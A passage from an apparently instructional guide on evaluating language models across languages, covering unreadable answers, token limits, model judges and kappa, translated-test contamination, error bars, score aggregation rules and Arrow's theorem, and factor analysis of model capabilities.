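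A model may also give the right answer in the wrong language. If someone asks in Swahili for the capital of Australia and the model replies in English that it is Canberra, the reply is correct but may be no use to the person who asked. It is best to record both the share of answers that are correct and the share that are in the requested language.

### Answers that the software can't read

Scoring software sometimes can't find an answer in a model's reply, and the rule for handling these cases can change the score a lot. In the English part of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), the software could extract only 97 of a small Qwen model's 137 multiple-choice answers, and 52 of those were correct. A second model reread the other 40 replies and found 15 more correct answers. The Qwen model's accuracy is 53.6% if unreadable answers are excluded, 48.9% after the rereading, and 38.0% if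 unreadable answers count as wrong.

If such failures are more common in Swahili than in English, the rule can create a gap between the languages or hide one. Burkert and colleagues also used a second model to reread answers. It saw only the reply and decided whether it meant yes or no in any language. They needed it for fewer than 2% of replies and found no mistakes in the roughly 50 cases per language that they checked.

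Length limits can also produce unreadable answers. Models process text as tokens, and the same amount of text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Burkert and colleagues found that, per character, close European languages needed about 1.1 times as many tokens as English, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean needed 2.5 to 4.7 times as many. For Tigrinya, the ratio was 3.4 with Google's system and 10 or more with those of Mistral and NVIDIA. These ratios overstate the difference for Chinese, because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

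Suppose an evaluator allows 1,000 tokens per reply, and a typical English reply takes 400, with the answer at the end. If the same reply takes three times as many tokens in Khmer, the limit would cut it off before the answer, and the evaluator would mark the model wrong even though it had solved the problem. Raising the limit until almost no replies reach it, in any language, avoids this. Long prompts cause a similar problem, because fewer worked examples fit in the model's context window.

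### Model judges

A letter of condolence or a summary has no answer key, so evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. But the judge may itself be weak in the language it is grading.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with native speakers in 47 language varieties. One of its 6,423 prompts asks how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering. Models wrote two replies to each prompt, and at least three native speakers from the region rated each reply from 1 to 5. The raters' agreement was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

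The judges did much worse. GPT-4.1, the best judge without special training, agreed with the native speakers on the winner, or on a tie, for 59% of the pairs when it saw both replies side by side, but only 42% when it graded them one at a time. Written criteria for each grade also helped, mainly when judges graded single replies. After training on human ratings, one judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers used another trained judge to improve a model, model graders rated the improvement 0.6 points higher than people did.

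Newer judges may be better, and some decisions are easier. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges only had to decide whether a model had agreed to write misinformation. They matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages but were less reliable in Igbo.

A judge's marks also depend on the language of its instructions. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four judges rate texts in 27 languages on a five-point scale. People had written most of the texts as examples of good answers, so a good judge should have given them high marks in every language. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average mark for the same texts by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

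Some researchers skip the check that would reveal such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed 33 studies and found eight that never compared the judge's scores with human judgments or known correct answers. Another study used a judge in five languages but checked it only in English.

Agreement among several judges is weak evidence that their grades are correct. The three judges in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* agreed more often in Kiswahili than in English. The Kiswahili answers may have been easier to grade, or the judges may have had the same gaps in their Kiswahili.

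Burkert and colleagues avoid judging low-resource languages directly. A model translates an English sentence into, say, Dzongkha and back, and judges compare the two English versions. On 300 such pairs, the average score from three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average from three human linguists, and agreement was no worse for low-resource languages. However, the judges can't detect errors in the Dzongkha that disappear in the translation back to English.

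### Checking a judge on a small sample

An evaluator can check a judge with a few hundred answers per language:

1. Draw equal numbers of answers that the judge accepted and rejected.
2. Have native speakers grade them without seeing the judge's marks.
3. Compare the two separately for each language and type of answer.
4. Use the result to correct the judge's score.

Equal numbers matter because a judge can look good merely by accepting everything. If native speakers accept 95 of 100 answers and the judge accepts all 100, they agree on 95%, although the judge has not found a single bad answer. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

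κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side accepts answers. Both are 0.95 in this example, so κ is 0. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports real cases with high agreement and a κ of 0.

The third step matters because a single average can hide a weakness. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of new Korean words, the judge agreed with a human grader on 91% of single-word answers, but on only 72% of definitions that depended on how people use the word.

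For the correction, let a be the share of all answers that the judge accepts, c the share of its accepted answers that native speakers also accept, and m the share of its rejected answers that they would have accepted:

corrected accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × m

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of the English answers and 66% of the Swahili ones, and native speakers check 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers in each language. In English, they accept 97 of the answers the judge accepted and 7 of those it rejected, so the corrected accuracy is 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.07 = 70%. In Swahili, they accept 82 and 16 respectively, so the corrected accuracy is 0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.16 = 60%. The judge was too lenient in Swahili, which made a 10-point gap between the languages look like 4 points. With only 200 answers checked, the corrected Swahili figure has a margin of error of at least 5 points, but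 it is still much better than the judge's uncorrected 66%.

### Contamination through translation

If test questions appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, the model can get them right from memory. Researchers usually check for this by searching the training data for the wording of the questions, or by testing whether the model predicts that wording unusually well. Neither method works well if the model was trained on a translation of the questions.

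Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, deliberately trained models on translated test questions and then tested them in English. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after it was trained on the Spanish version, and to 71.1% after it was trained on the Chinese version. Three existing detection methods missed nearly all such cases.

Yao and colleagues instead replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. The question about the body's normal state might then offer homeostasis, a peace treaty, a chemical element and a court ruling. This version should be easier for a model that can work out the answer. A model that has memorised the test's answers may choose wrongly, because all four options are correct answers to some question in the test. A score that fails to rise is therefore a warning sign of memorisation.

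Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, did a similar experiment with Arabic translations and four small models. All four improved on the English MMLU, and Mistral improved most, from 57.7% to 69.0%. To detect the contamination, the researchers asked each question in English, Arabic and French with the options shuffled, and counted how often a model gave the same answer in all three. Qwen did so 9% of the time before training on half of the Arabic questions and 80% of the time afterward.

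This test can justify suspicion of contamination but can't prove it, because a model that knows physiology will also answer consistently in three languages. Abbas and colleagues could compare each model with a clean copy, which an outside evaluator usually doesn't have. Mistral's consistency also changed only modestly, despite its large gain in accuracy.

Because both experiments used deliberate training, they don't show how much contamination inflates published scores, but they do suggest a problem with comparing scores between languages. Training on Spanish, French and Italian translations of MMLU raised English scores more than training on Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones did. If memorised English answers carry over in the same way, which neither experiment tested, a model that had seen the English MMLU would gain more on a Spanish translation than on a Korean one, and part of the gap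 between its Spanish and Korean scores would come from memorisation.

Preventing contamination is easier than detecting it. Burkert and colleagues keep their test questions private and publish only examples that they don't use for scoring. If the questions come from public websites, an evaluator can at least search for them. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) searched a very large collection of web text for the sources of its Korean mathematics problems and found 149 matching documents. A match means that a model could have been trained on the source, but not that it memorised the problem.

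### When a gap between languages is real

Even a clean test includes only some of the questions it could have, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample. The standard error for one language is then √(p(1 − p) / n), the same formula used earlier in choosing between many languages and many questions, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that.

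If a model scores 80% on 400 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2 points, and the 95% margin of error is ±3.9 points. If it scores 70% on the 224 items in the Estonian part of INCLUDE, the margin is ±6.0 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. Burkert and colleagues ran each model three times per language on a grammar test with 100 sentences per language, and a model's best and worst runs in a language typically differed by 22 points. They therefore report results from a setting that removes most of the randomness. Miller advises against changing that setting just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested, and recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. I think Miller's approach is better for judging a product that will run with the randomness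 on, though it costs more.

Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 74% in Korean, on 400 different questions in each language. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(2.0² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.0 points

The margin of error is 5.8 points, so the true gap could be from almost nothing to about 12 points. The Korean questions may also just be harder.

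If both tests use the same 400 questions, the evaluator can compare the answers one by one:

| | Right in Korean | Wrong in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 288 | 32 |
| Wrong in English | 8 | 72 |

The scores are still 80% and 74%, but 360 questions had the same result in both languages, so they don't show which language is harder for the model. Of the other 40, the model answered 32 correctly only in the higher-scoring language and 8 only in the other. If it were equally good in both, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 5,500 tries. With the formula for small trials, where q is the share of questions with different results (10%) and d is the gap (6%), the standard error is √((0.10 − 0.06²) / 400) = 1.6 points. This puts the gap between 3 and 9 points, a range about half as wide as the earlier one.

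When scores are pooled across languages, the standard error has to account for translations of the same question. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, but its 2,500 items are not independent, because a hard problem tends to be hard in every language. Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points after allowing for this, compared with 0.86 from the simple formula, which treats every item as independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does both this calculation and the paired comparison.

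When many languages are compared with English, some gaps will look real by chance. At the usual 95% level, this would probably happen in one or two of 30 comparisons. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The Korean result above would still meet this stricter threshold with 30 languages.

None of these calculations allow for faulty questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper by the developers of an Arabic model, describes a translated problem that asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet several times. The answer key has 130, five times the 26 letters of the English alphabet, but Arabic has 28 letters, so the sensible answer is 140. When the developers removed faulty items from MedAraBench, a set of Arabic medical questions, their largest model's score rose by 13.7 points. The sampling margin for a test of nearly 5,000 questions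 would be less than 1.5 points.

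## Combining scores across tasks and languages

An evaluator who tests ten models in 30 languages ends up with 300 scores for a single task. Readers will mostly want to know which model is best, and the answer can depend on how the evaluator combines the scores. Take two imaginary models and three languages:

| Speakers of the language | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 million | 90 | 80 |
| 300 million | 80 | 78 |
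| 20 million | 40 | 70 |

### Four ways to get one number

Let s(l) be a model's score in language l, n(l) the number of people who speak that language, and L the number of languages. Three of the usual rules are:

plain average = Σ s(l) / L

speaker-weighted average = Σ n(l) × s(l) / Σ n(l)

lowest score = min s(l)

The fourth, mean win rate, compares a model with each of its opponents. If there are m models and w(j) is the share of languages in which the model beats opponent j, then:

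mean win rate = Σ w(j) / (m − 1)

The speaker-weighted average for X is (1,000 × 90 + 300 × 80 + 20 × 40) / 1,320 = 87.0. The four rules split evenly:

| Rule | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.0 | 76.0 | Y |
| Speaker-weighted average | 87.0 | 79.4 | X |
| Lowest score | 40 | 70 | Y |
| Mean win rate | 0.67 | 0.33 | X |

### What each rule values

Most benchmarks rank models by their average score, which *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) says rests on "unspoken utilitarian" principles. Across languages, a plain average is a slightly odd kind of utilitarianism, because it gives equal weight to each language rather than to each person. In the example, each speaker of the smallest language counts 50 times as much as each speaker of the largest. This makes sense for anyone who thinks every language community should have a working model, whatever its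 size.

The plain average also depends on what the evaluator lists as a language. If a test covers Standard Arabic, five Arabic dialects and Korean, and each counts as one language, Arabic makes up six sevenths of the average. Averaging the Arabic scores first would reduce Arabic's share to half.

Speaker weighting counts people equally, so the average is roughly the model's score in a randomly chosen speaker's language, although people who speak several of the languages count more than once. The drawback is that small languages barely affect the average. If X's score in the smallest language fell from 40 to 0, its weighted average would drop by only 0.6 points.

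An evaluator can compromise between these two averages by weighting each language by n(l)^a, where a = 0 gives the plain average, a = 1 gives the speaker-weighted one, and a = 0.5 weights by the square root of the number of speakers. X leads whenever a is above about 0.25. Reporting this threshold may be more useful than defending one value of a, since readers can see how much they would have to favour small languages to prefer Y.

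Judging a model by its lowest score gives priority to the language it serves worst. This could suit an emergency helpline that has to work for every caller, but the other scores don't count, so a model that scored 41 in all three languages would beat X. The lowest score also tends to fall by chance as more languages are tested. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in every language and each test has 200 questions, its lowest score would average about 65% with ten languages and about 63% with 50.

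Mean win rate weights every language equally and ignores the size of each win. X's 2-point lead in the middle language counts as much as Y's 30-point lead in the smallest one.

### Averages and win rates on real scores

When tasks use different scales, it can be sensible to count which model wins and ignore the margin. The long-text leaderboard that Stanford CRFM published in 2025 averages five scores, including accuracy on multiple-choice questions about novels and a measure of word overlap for summaries. The 11 models' summary scores ranged only from 0.110 to 0.176, while their scores on one question-answering task ranged from 0.35 to 0.70, so a simple average gives summarisation very little influence. Llama 4 Scout had the highest summary score but came eighth overall.

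Calculating win rates from the same published scores, with a tie as half a win, changes the order below first place:

| Model | Average score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.72 |

Ranking by win rate moves GPT-4.1 mini from second to fifth and Llama 4 Maverick from fifth to second. Mini led Maverick by 4 and 9 points on the two question-answering tasks. Maverick led by 7 points on the multiple-choice questions, 0.7 on finding an earlier reply, and 0.1 on summaries. That gives Maverick three wins to two, but each task had only 100 items, and its two smallest leads could easily be due to chance. Neither order is clearly right, and the evidence mostly suggests that the four models ranked second to fifth are about equally good.

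### Rankings that depend on who else is ranked

Mean win rate has a stranger property, which is that adding a third model can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose A beats B in three of five languages. A's win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Then the evaluator adds C, and the orders are:

| Languages | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

A beats C in three of the five languages, so its mean win rate is still (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. B beats C in all five, so its mean win rate rises to (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7. B now leads A, although their scores have not changed and C is worse than B in every language.

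This has happened on HELM, which originally ranked models by mean win rate. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that its top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the list included the weaker Cohere Medium. They expect such cases to be common, because companies often release several sizes of a model, and the small ones tend to have the same strengths as the large one. A company could even enter extra small models deliberately to raise the large one's rank. If B's developer entered four models like C instead of one, B's win rate would rise to 0.88 while A's stayed at 0.6.

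In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They averaged models' ranks on accuracy, speed and output length, which gives the same order as mean win rate. In 44 of the subjects, adding one model could change the order of some of the 15 most accurate models. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth when they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15.

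Rankings depend on the choice of tests as well as the choice of models. Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly resampled HELM's 16 scenarios with replacement to imitate other choices its designers might have made. Two models at the top had a 22% chance of swapping places, which fell to 14% when each dataset counted separately instead of as part of a larger scenario.

### Arrow's theorem

A better rule for combining rankings might seem to be the solution. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has a serious flaw. His theorem is about voters who rank candidates, but languages can take the place of voters and models the place of candidates. With at least three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

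- It accepts any combination of rankings and always produces a consistent overall order.
- If every language puts A above B, the overall order does too.
- Whether A is above B overall depends only on which of the two is ahead in each language, and other models make no difference.
- No single language settles every comparison regardless of the others.

Mean win rate fails the third condition, as the example with C shows. An obvious alternative is majority voting on each pair of models, where A ranks above B if it wins in more languages. This meets the third condition but can fail the first. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's formal logic questions, with three metrics as the voters:

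| Metric | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three metrics. A majority vote across the metrics therefore produces a cycle and no best model.

The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings and ignore the scores behind them. Averages avoid the problem because adding another model can't change the averages of the others. But averaging treats a point in one language as worth the same as a point in another. This is reasonable for a well-translated parallel benchmark, but harder to defend for local exams of unequal difficulty or for an average of accuracy and word overlap.

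### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that problems are possible but not how large they are in practice. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) measures their size in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates.

They define diversity as disagreement between the tasks' rankings. If n tasks rank m models, R(i) is the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ is the average of these sums, then:

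diversity = 1 − 12 Σ (R(i) − R̄)² / (n² (m³ − m))

Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically, and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. In the five-language example, A's ranks add up to 9, B's to 8 and C's to 13, with an average of 10. The squared differences from that average add up to 14, so diversity is 1 − 12 × 14 / (25 × 24) = 0.72.

Zhang and Hardt's second measure, sensitivity, is how much the overall ranking can change after changes that keep the order of the models within each task the same. For benchmarks that use win rates, they take the top 20% of models and search for the other models that, when added, most change the order of that top group. For benchmarks that average scores, they replace some of the correct answers in each task with random ones and search for the amount of replacement in each task that changes the ranking most. This shrinks the differences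 between models on a task without reversing them.

| Benchmark | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models that change order | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

More diverse benchmarks were generally less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates.

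Part of this follows from the definitions. If every task ranks the models identically, no reweighting can change the overall order, so a benchmark with no diversity has to be stable. The figures are also worst cases, because they come from a computer search for the most disruptive changes. Some of the win-rate benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top 20% was about five models, and a move of half the possible distance was only two places.

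Drastic changes to the answer key are equivalent to changing the tasks' weights, so they are less artificial than they may sound. If the key kept all the correct answers in the largest language of the first example, 30% in the middle one and 2% in the smallest, X and Y would rank exactly as they do under speaker weighting, apart from chance. People do disagree about weights of this size. Even when every task kept at least half of its correct answers, one model could move about 45 places on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

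In multilingual benchmarks, model rankings in different languages usually agree closely, so diversity is low and most pairs of models should keep their order under any reasonable weights. However, GLUE also had low diversity, and one of its models could still move 62 places in the ranking. Evaluators can measure the diversity and sensitivity of their own results with the methods in Zhang and Hardt's *BenchBench*.

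### When a consistent ranking is possible

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real tests may never produce the ones that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns, each of which prevents cycles in majority voting, though the first two guarantee this only when the number of voters is odd.

Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged on a line so that each voter ranks them lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Small, medium and large models might form such a line, with speed favouring the small models and accuracy the large ones. Rankings are group-separable if any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other. The strictest pattern is near-agreement, where any two voters disagree about at most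 one pair of models.

The five-language example is single-peaked when the models are placed on a line in the order A, B, C. Majority voting therefore gives a consistent ranking, which is also A, B, C. A ranks ahead of B whether or not C is included, which is not true under mean win rate.

To see how common these patterns are, Gordienko and colleagues took 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics from HELM's MMLU results. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. This probably overstates how often voters with different priorities agree, because four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer. The results for three metrics at a time show how much this matters:

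| Metrics that vote | Rankings are single-peaked | Majority vote is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two versions of accuracy, plus speed or length | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One version of accuracy, plus speed and length | 39.8% | 80.8% |

In the middle row, two of the three metrics are nearly identical and can outvote the third, so a consistent result is unsurprising. The last row is a fairer test, and majority voting still worked in about four out of five cases.

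The patterns also become rarer as the number of models grows. With three metrics, rankings of three models were single-peaked 92.6% of the time, but rankings of nine models were single-peaked only 22.6% of the time. Majority voting gave consistent results 98.3% of the time with three models and 80.0% with nine, a much smaller drop.

Gordienko and colleagues did not test languages as voters, although their method allows it. With 20 models and 91 languages, near-agreement is practically impossible, because sampling error alone will swap some models with similar scores. One unusual language out of 91 could also stop the rankings from being single-peaked. Cycles may still be rare, since languages tend to agree more than accuracy and speed do. The sensible approach is to skip the patterns and check the majority results directly, which Gordienko and colleagues recommend when none of the patterns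 holds:

1. If the majority results form a consistent order, report it.
2. If they don't, check whether one model beats every other.
3. If no model does, report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

They tried this on OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets for testing simpler prediction programs on accuracy and speed. Only four datasets had one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking, and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. Eighteen of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

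The long-text leaderboard supports only a partial ranking. GPT-4.1 beats each of the other models on at least four of the five tasks. The next four models all beat the remaining six, but they have no consistent order. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 mini beats Palmyra X5, and Palmyra X5 ties with Maverick. Ranking GPT-4.1 first, followed by these four as a group, agrees with both the averages and the win rates.

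Like mean win rate, majority voting ignores the size of a lead, so it ranks X above Y despite Y's 30-point advantage in the smallest language. Weighting the votes by number of speakers can make the method worse. The largest language in that example has 76% of the speakers, so it would decide every vote by itself, which Arrow's last condition rules out.

### Whether to publish one number

The best argument for publishing a single combined score is that readers will calculate one anyway. If an evaluator publishes 91 scores without a summary, each developer can advertise whichever average favours its own model. Fixing the average in advance makes this harder. The average is also less noisy than the score in any one language, and it makes progress easier to follow over the years.

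The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Like an IQ test, it is meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks, and it gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. A model's score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

That works well for comparing general ability, but less well for neglected languages. For example, nearly all the models were probably guessing on INCLUDE-2.0's Oromo questions, so an index that weighted languages by signal could give Oromo very little influence, even though the low scores are important to its speakers.

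The choice of formula also changes which improvements raise a developer's score the most. Improving X's score in the largest language from 90 to 91 would add 0.76 points to its speaker-weighted average. Improving its score in the smallest from 40 to 70 would add only 0.45, even though this might make a useless product useful. Under the plain average, the same improvements would add 0.33 and 10 points. Zhang and Hardt note the related problem that progress on easy tasks raises an average more than equally impressive progress on hard ones.

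Perlitz and colleagues advise evaluators to keep scores separate when the separate scores are meaningful, and scores for different languages clearly are. On balance, a single combined score is worth publishing if the evaluator chose the formula before seeing the results and reports the separate scores next to it, but it is a poor basis for a decision about any particular language.

### A report that keeps the languages visible

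For X and Y, with 400 questions in each language, the main table could look like this:

| Speakers | X | Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 million | 90% ± 3 | 80% ± 4 | X is better |
| 300 million | 80% ± 4 | 78% ± 4 | Too close to call |
| 20 million | 40% ± 5 | 70% ± 4 | Y is better |

One sentence under the table can give the overall result: Y has the higher plain average, 76 to 70, and X has the higher speaker-weighted average, 87 to 79. Even with 91 languages, the table should list every one, perhaps sorted by the best model's score so that the languages no model handles well are easy to find. It should also show whether the questions are translated or local.

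A pass mark can make the table more useful for deciding where to launch. If a support assistant must score 65% to be worth using, X passes in two languages with 1,300 million speakers in total, and Y passes in all three, with 1,320 million. Choosing the pass mark is another value judgment, though. At 85%, X would pass in one language and Y in none.

A missing score can change a ranking. If X had no score in the smallest language, which is its worst, its average would rise to 85, above Y's 76, and it would move from second place to first. Averages should cover only languages in which every model has a score, and the table should show the gaps as blanks. Anyone reporting win rates should also name all the models compared and recalculate every rate when that list changes.

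The evaluator should publish the scores as a spreadsheet so that readers can apply their own weights. For example, a phone company with customers in Kenya and Tanzania could give Swahili and English half the weight each.

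## What a broad set of tests shows about untested cases

Suppose an agricultural service in Uganda wants a model to answer farmers' questions in Luganda. The model has good scores on reading questions in Swahili and 20 other languages, but nobody has tested it in Luganda. Relying on those scores could involve four different inferences, and each needs its own evidence:

| Inference | Example | Evidence needed |
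|---|---|---|
| To new items | Other reading questions in Swahili | A random sample of items that the model didn't see in training |
| To new tasks | Summarising a leaflet in Swahili | A check that scores on some tasks predict scores on others |
| To new languages | Reading questions in Luganda | A check that scores in some languages predict scores in others |
| To real use | A farmer asking about a sick goat | A trial with real requests |

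The step from tested items to new ones is the best understood because the usual margin of error covers it, unless the new questions are harder or the texts longer. The other three steps depend on how tasks, languages and uses relate to each other, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

Benchmark names such as "reasoning" often obscure the fact that applying the results to new tasks requires an inference. Bean and colleagues' review showed that many papers offer no evidence that a test measures the ability in its name, so readers have to look for that evidence elsewhere.

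### Whether one ability explains most scores

If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, a single hidden quantity may explain much of the pattern. Factor analysis estimates such quantities, called factors, from the correlations between tests. With one factor, the standardised score of model i on test j is:

z(i, j) = λ(j) × g(i) + e(i, j)

Here g is the model's level on the factor, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and e is everything else. If λ is 0.8 for two tests, the factor explains 0.8² = 64% of the variation between models on each test, and the two tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

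In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to HELM results and found three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text). Several later studies found one dominant factor instead, including *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

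| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests used questions from MMLU, which probably helped raise the average correlation to 0.73. In people, the average correlation between different tests of mental ability is about 0.45 to 0.50. Burnell and colleagues used a wider mix of tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56, but their three-factor model fitted the data poorly, and 17 of their 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a sign that factor analysis needs tests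 of nearly every relevant ability. Psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people.

The number of skills an analysis finds also depends on its method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight, including specialised knowledge and social and ethical judgment. It used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to spread whatever the tests have in common across them. Eight skills or one general factor can therefore describe much the same scores.

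It is also unclear what the general factor is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In its analysis of 19 tasks, a single factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation. When the analysis allowed for size and for the S-shaped relationship between ability and scores, the largest factor explained only 41%. But size can't be the whole explanation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, so a straight-line relationship with size would explain only about 29% of the differences between models in that factor.

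A strong general factor makes it reasonable to expect that a model that does well on ten tests will do well on an eleventh of the same kind, but it is less reliable for predicting results on unusual tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the two abilities are unrelated.

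One ability can also get worse as another improves. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. An evaluator who tested only reasoning would have missed the decline.

### Predicting a task from other tasks

The most direct way to find out whether a set of tests says anything about an untested task is to treat a tested task as if it were untested. *Quantifying construct validity* did this with its 19 tasks, which come from a difficult part of BIG-bench. For each task in turn, the procedure was:

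1. Leave the task out and estimate each model's abilities from the other 18.
2. Use the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to scores on the missing task.
3. Predict the scores of the remaining 20% and compare the predictions with the real results.

The errors below are averages of squared errors on a transformed scale, so only their relative size is easy to interpret:

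| Basis of the prediction | Error on the lower 80% | Error on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Main components of the other scores | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Abilities estimated with size and measurement error taken into account | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Scores on other tasks were a much better guide than size. The last two methods were too close to tell apart statistically. All three did worse on the top models than on the models they were trained on, which is a problem for predicting how the next, stronger model will behave.

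The error also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the best method, it was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 4.8 for Web of Lies, where the model must work out who is telling the truth. The correlations between tasks give some indication of these differences. Two tasks that both involved looking up facts in a list had a correlation of 0.93, while the correlation between Web of Lies and a sports task was only 0.11.

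This was a fairly easy version of the problem because the procedure used weaker models' results on the missing task. If no model has tried a task, there are no results to show how the known abilities relate to it.

### How many independent tests there are

A benchmark in 42 languages sounds like 42 pieces of evidence. But if a model's score in one language largely predicts its score in the next, most of the tests repeat each other. Suppose that there are k tests, that the models' scores vary equally on each, and that every pair of tests has the same correlation r across models. The effective number of independent tests is then:

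n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This comes from the variance of an average. A model's strengths and weaknesses on unrelated tests tend to cancel out, so the models' averages end up close together, but they cancel out less on correlated tests. The formula gives the number of unrelated tests whose average would vary between models as much as the average of the k correlated tests.

With 42 languages, as in Global MMLU, a correlation of 0.9 gives 42 / (1 + 41 × 0.9) = 42 / 37.9, or about 1.1 independent tests. A correlation of 0.5 gives 42 / 21.5, or about 2. Adding more languages can't raise the number of independent tests above 1/r, where r is the correlation.

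Under the same assumptions, the share of the variation between models in an untested language that the average of the tested ones explains is r² × n_eff:

| Correlation between languages | Effective number of tests from 42 languages | Explained by one language | Explained by 42 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 25% | 49% |
| 0.68 | 1.5 | 46% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 81% | 90% |

If the correlation between languages is 0.9, testing one language shows most of what testing the others would about which models are better. If it is 0.5, testing 42 languages is much more informative than testing one, but half of the variation remains unexplained, and testing 1,000 would hardly change that.

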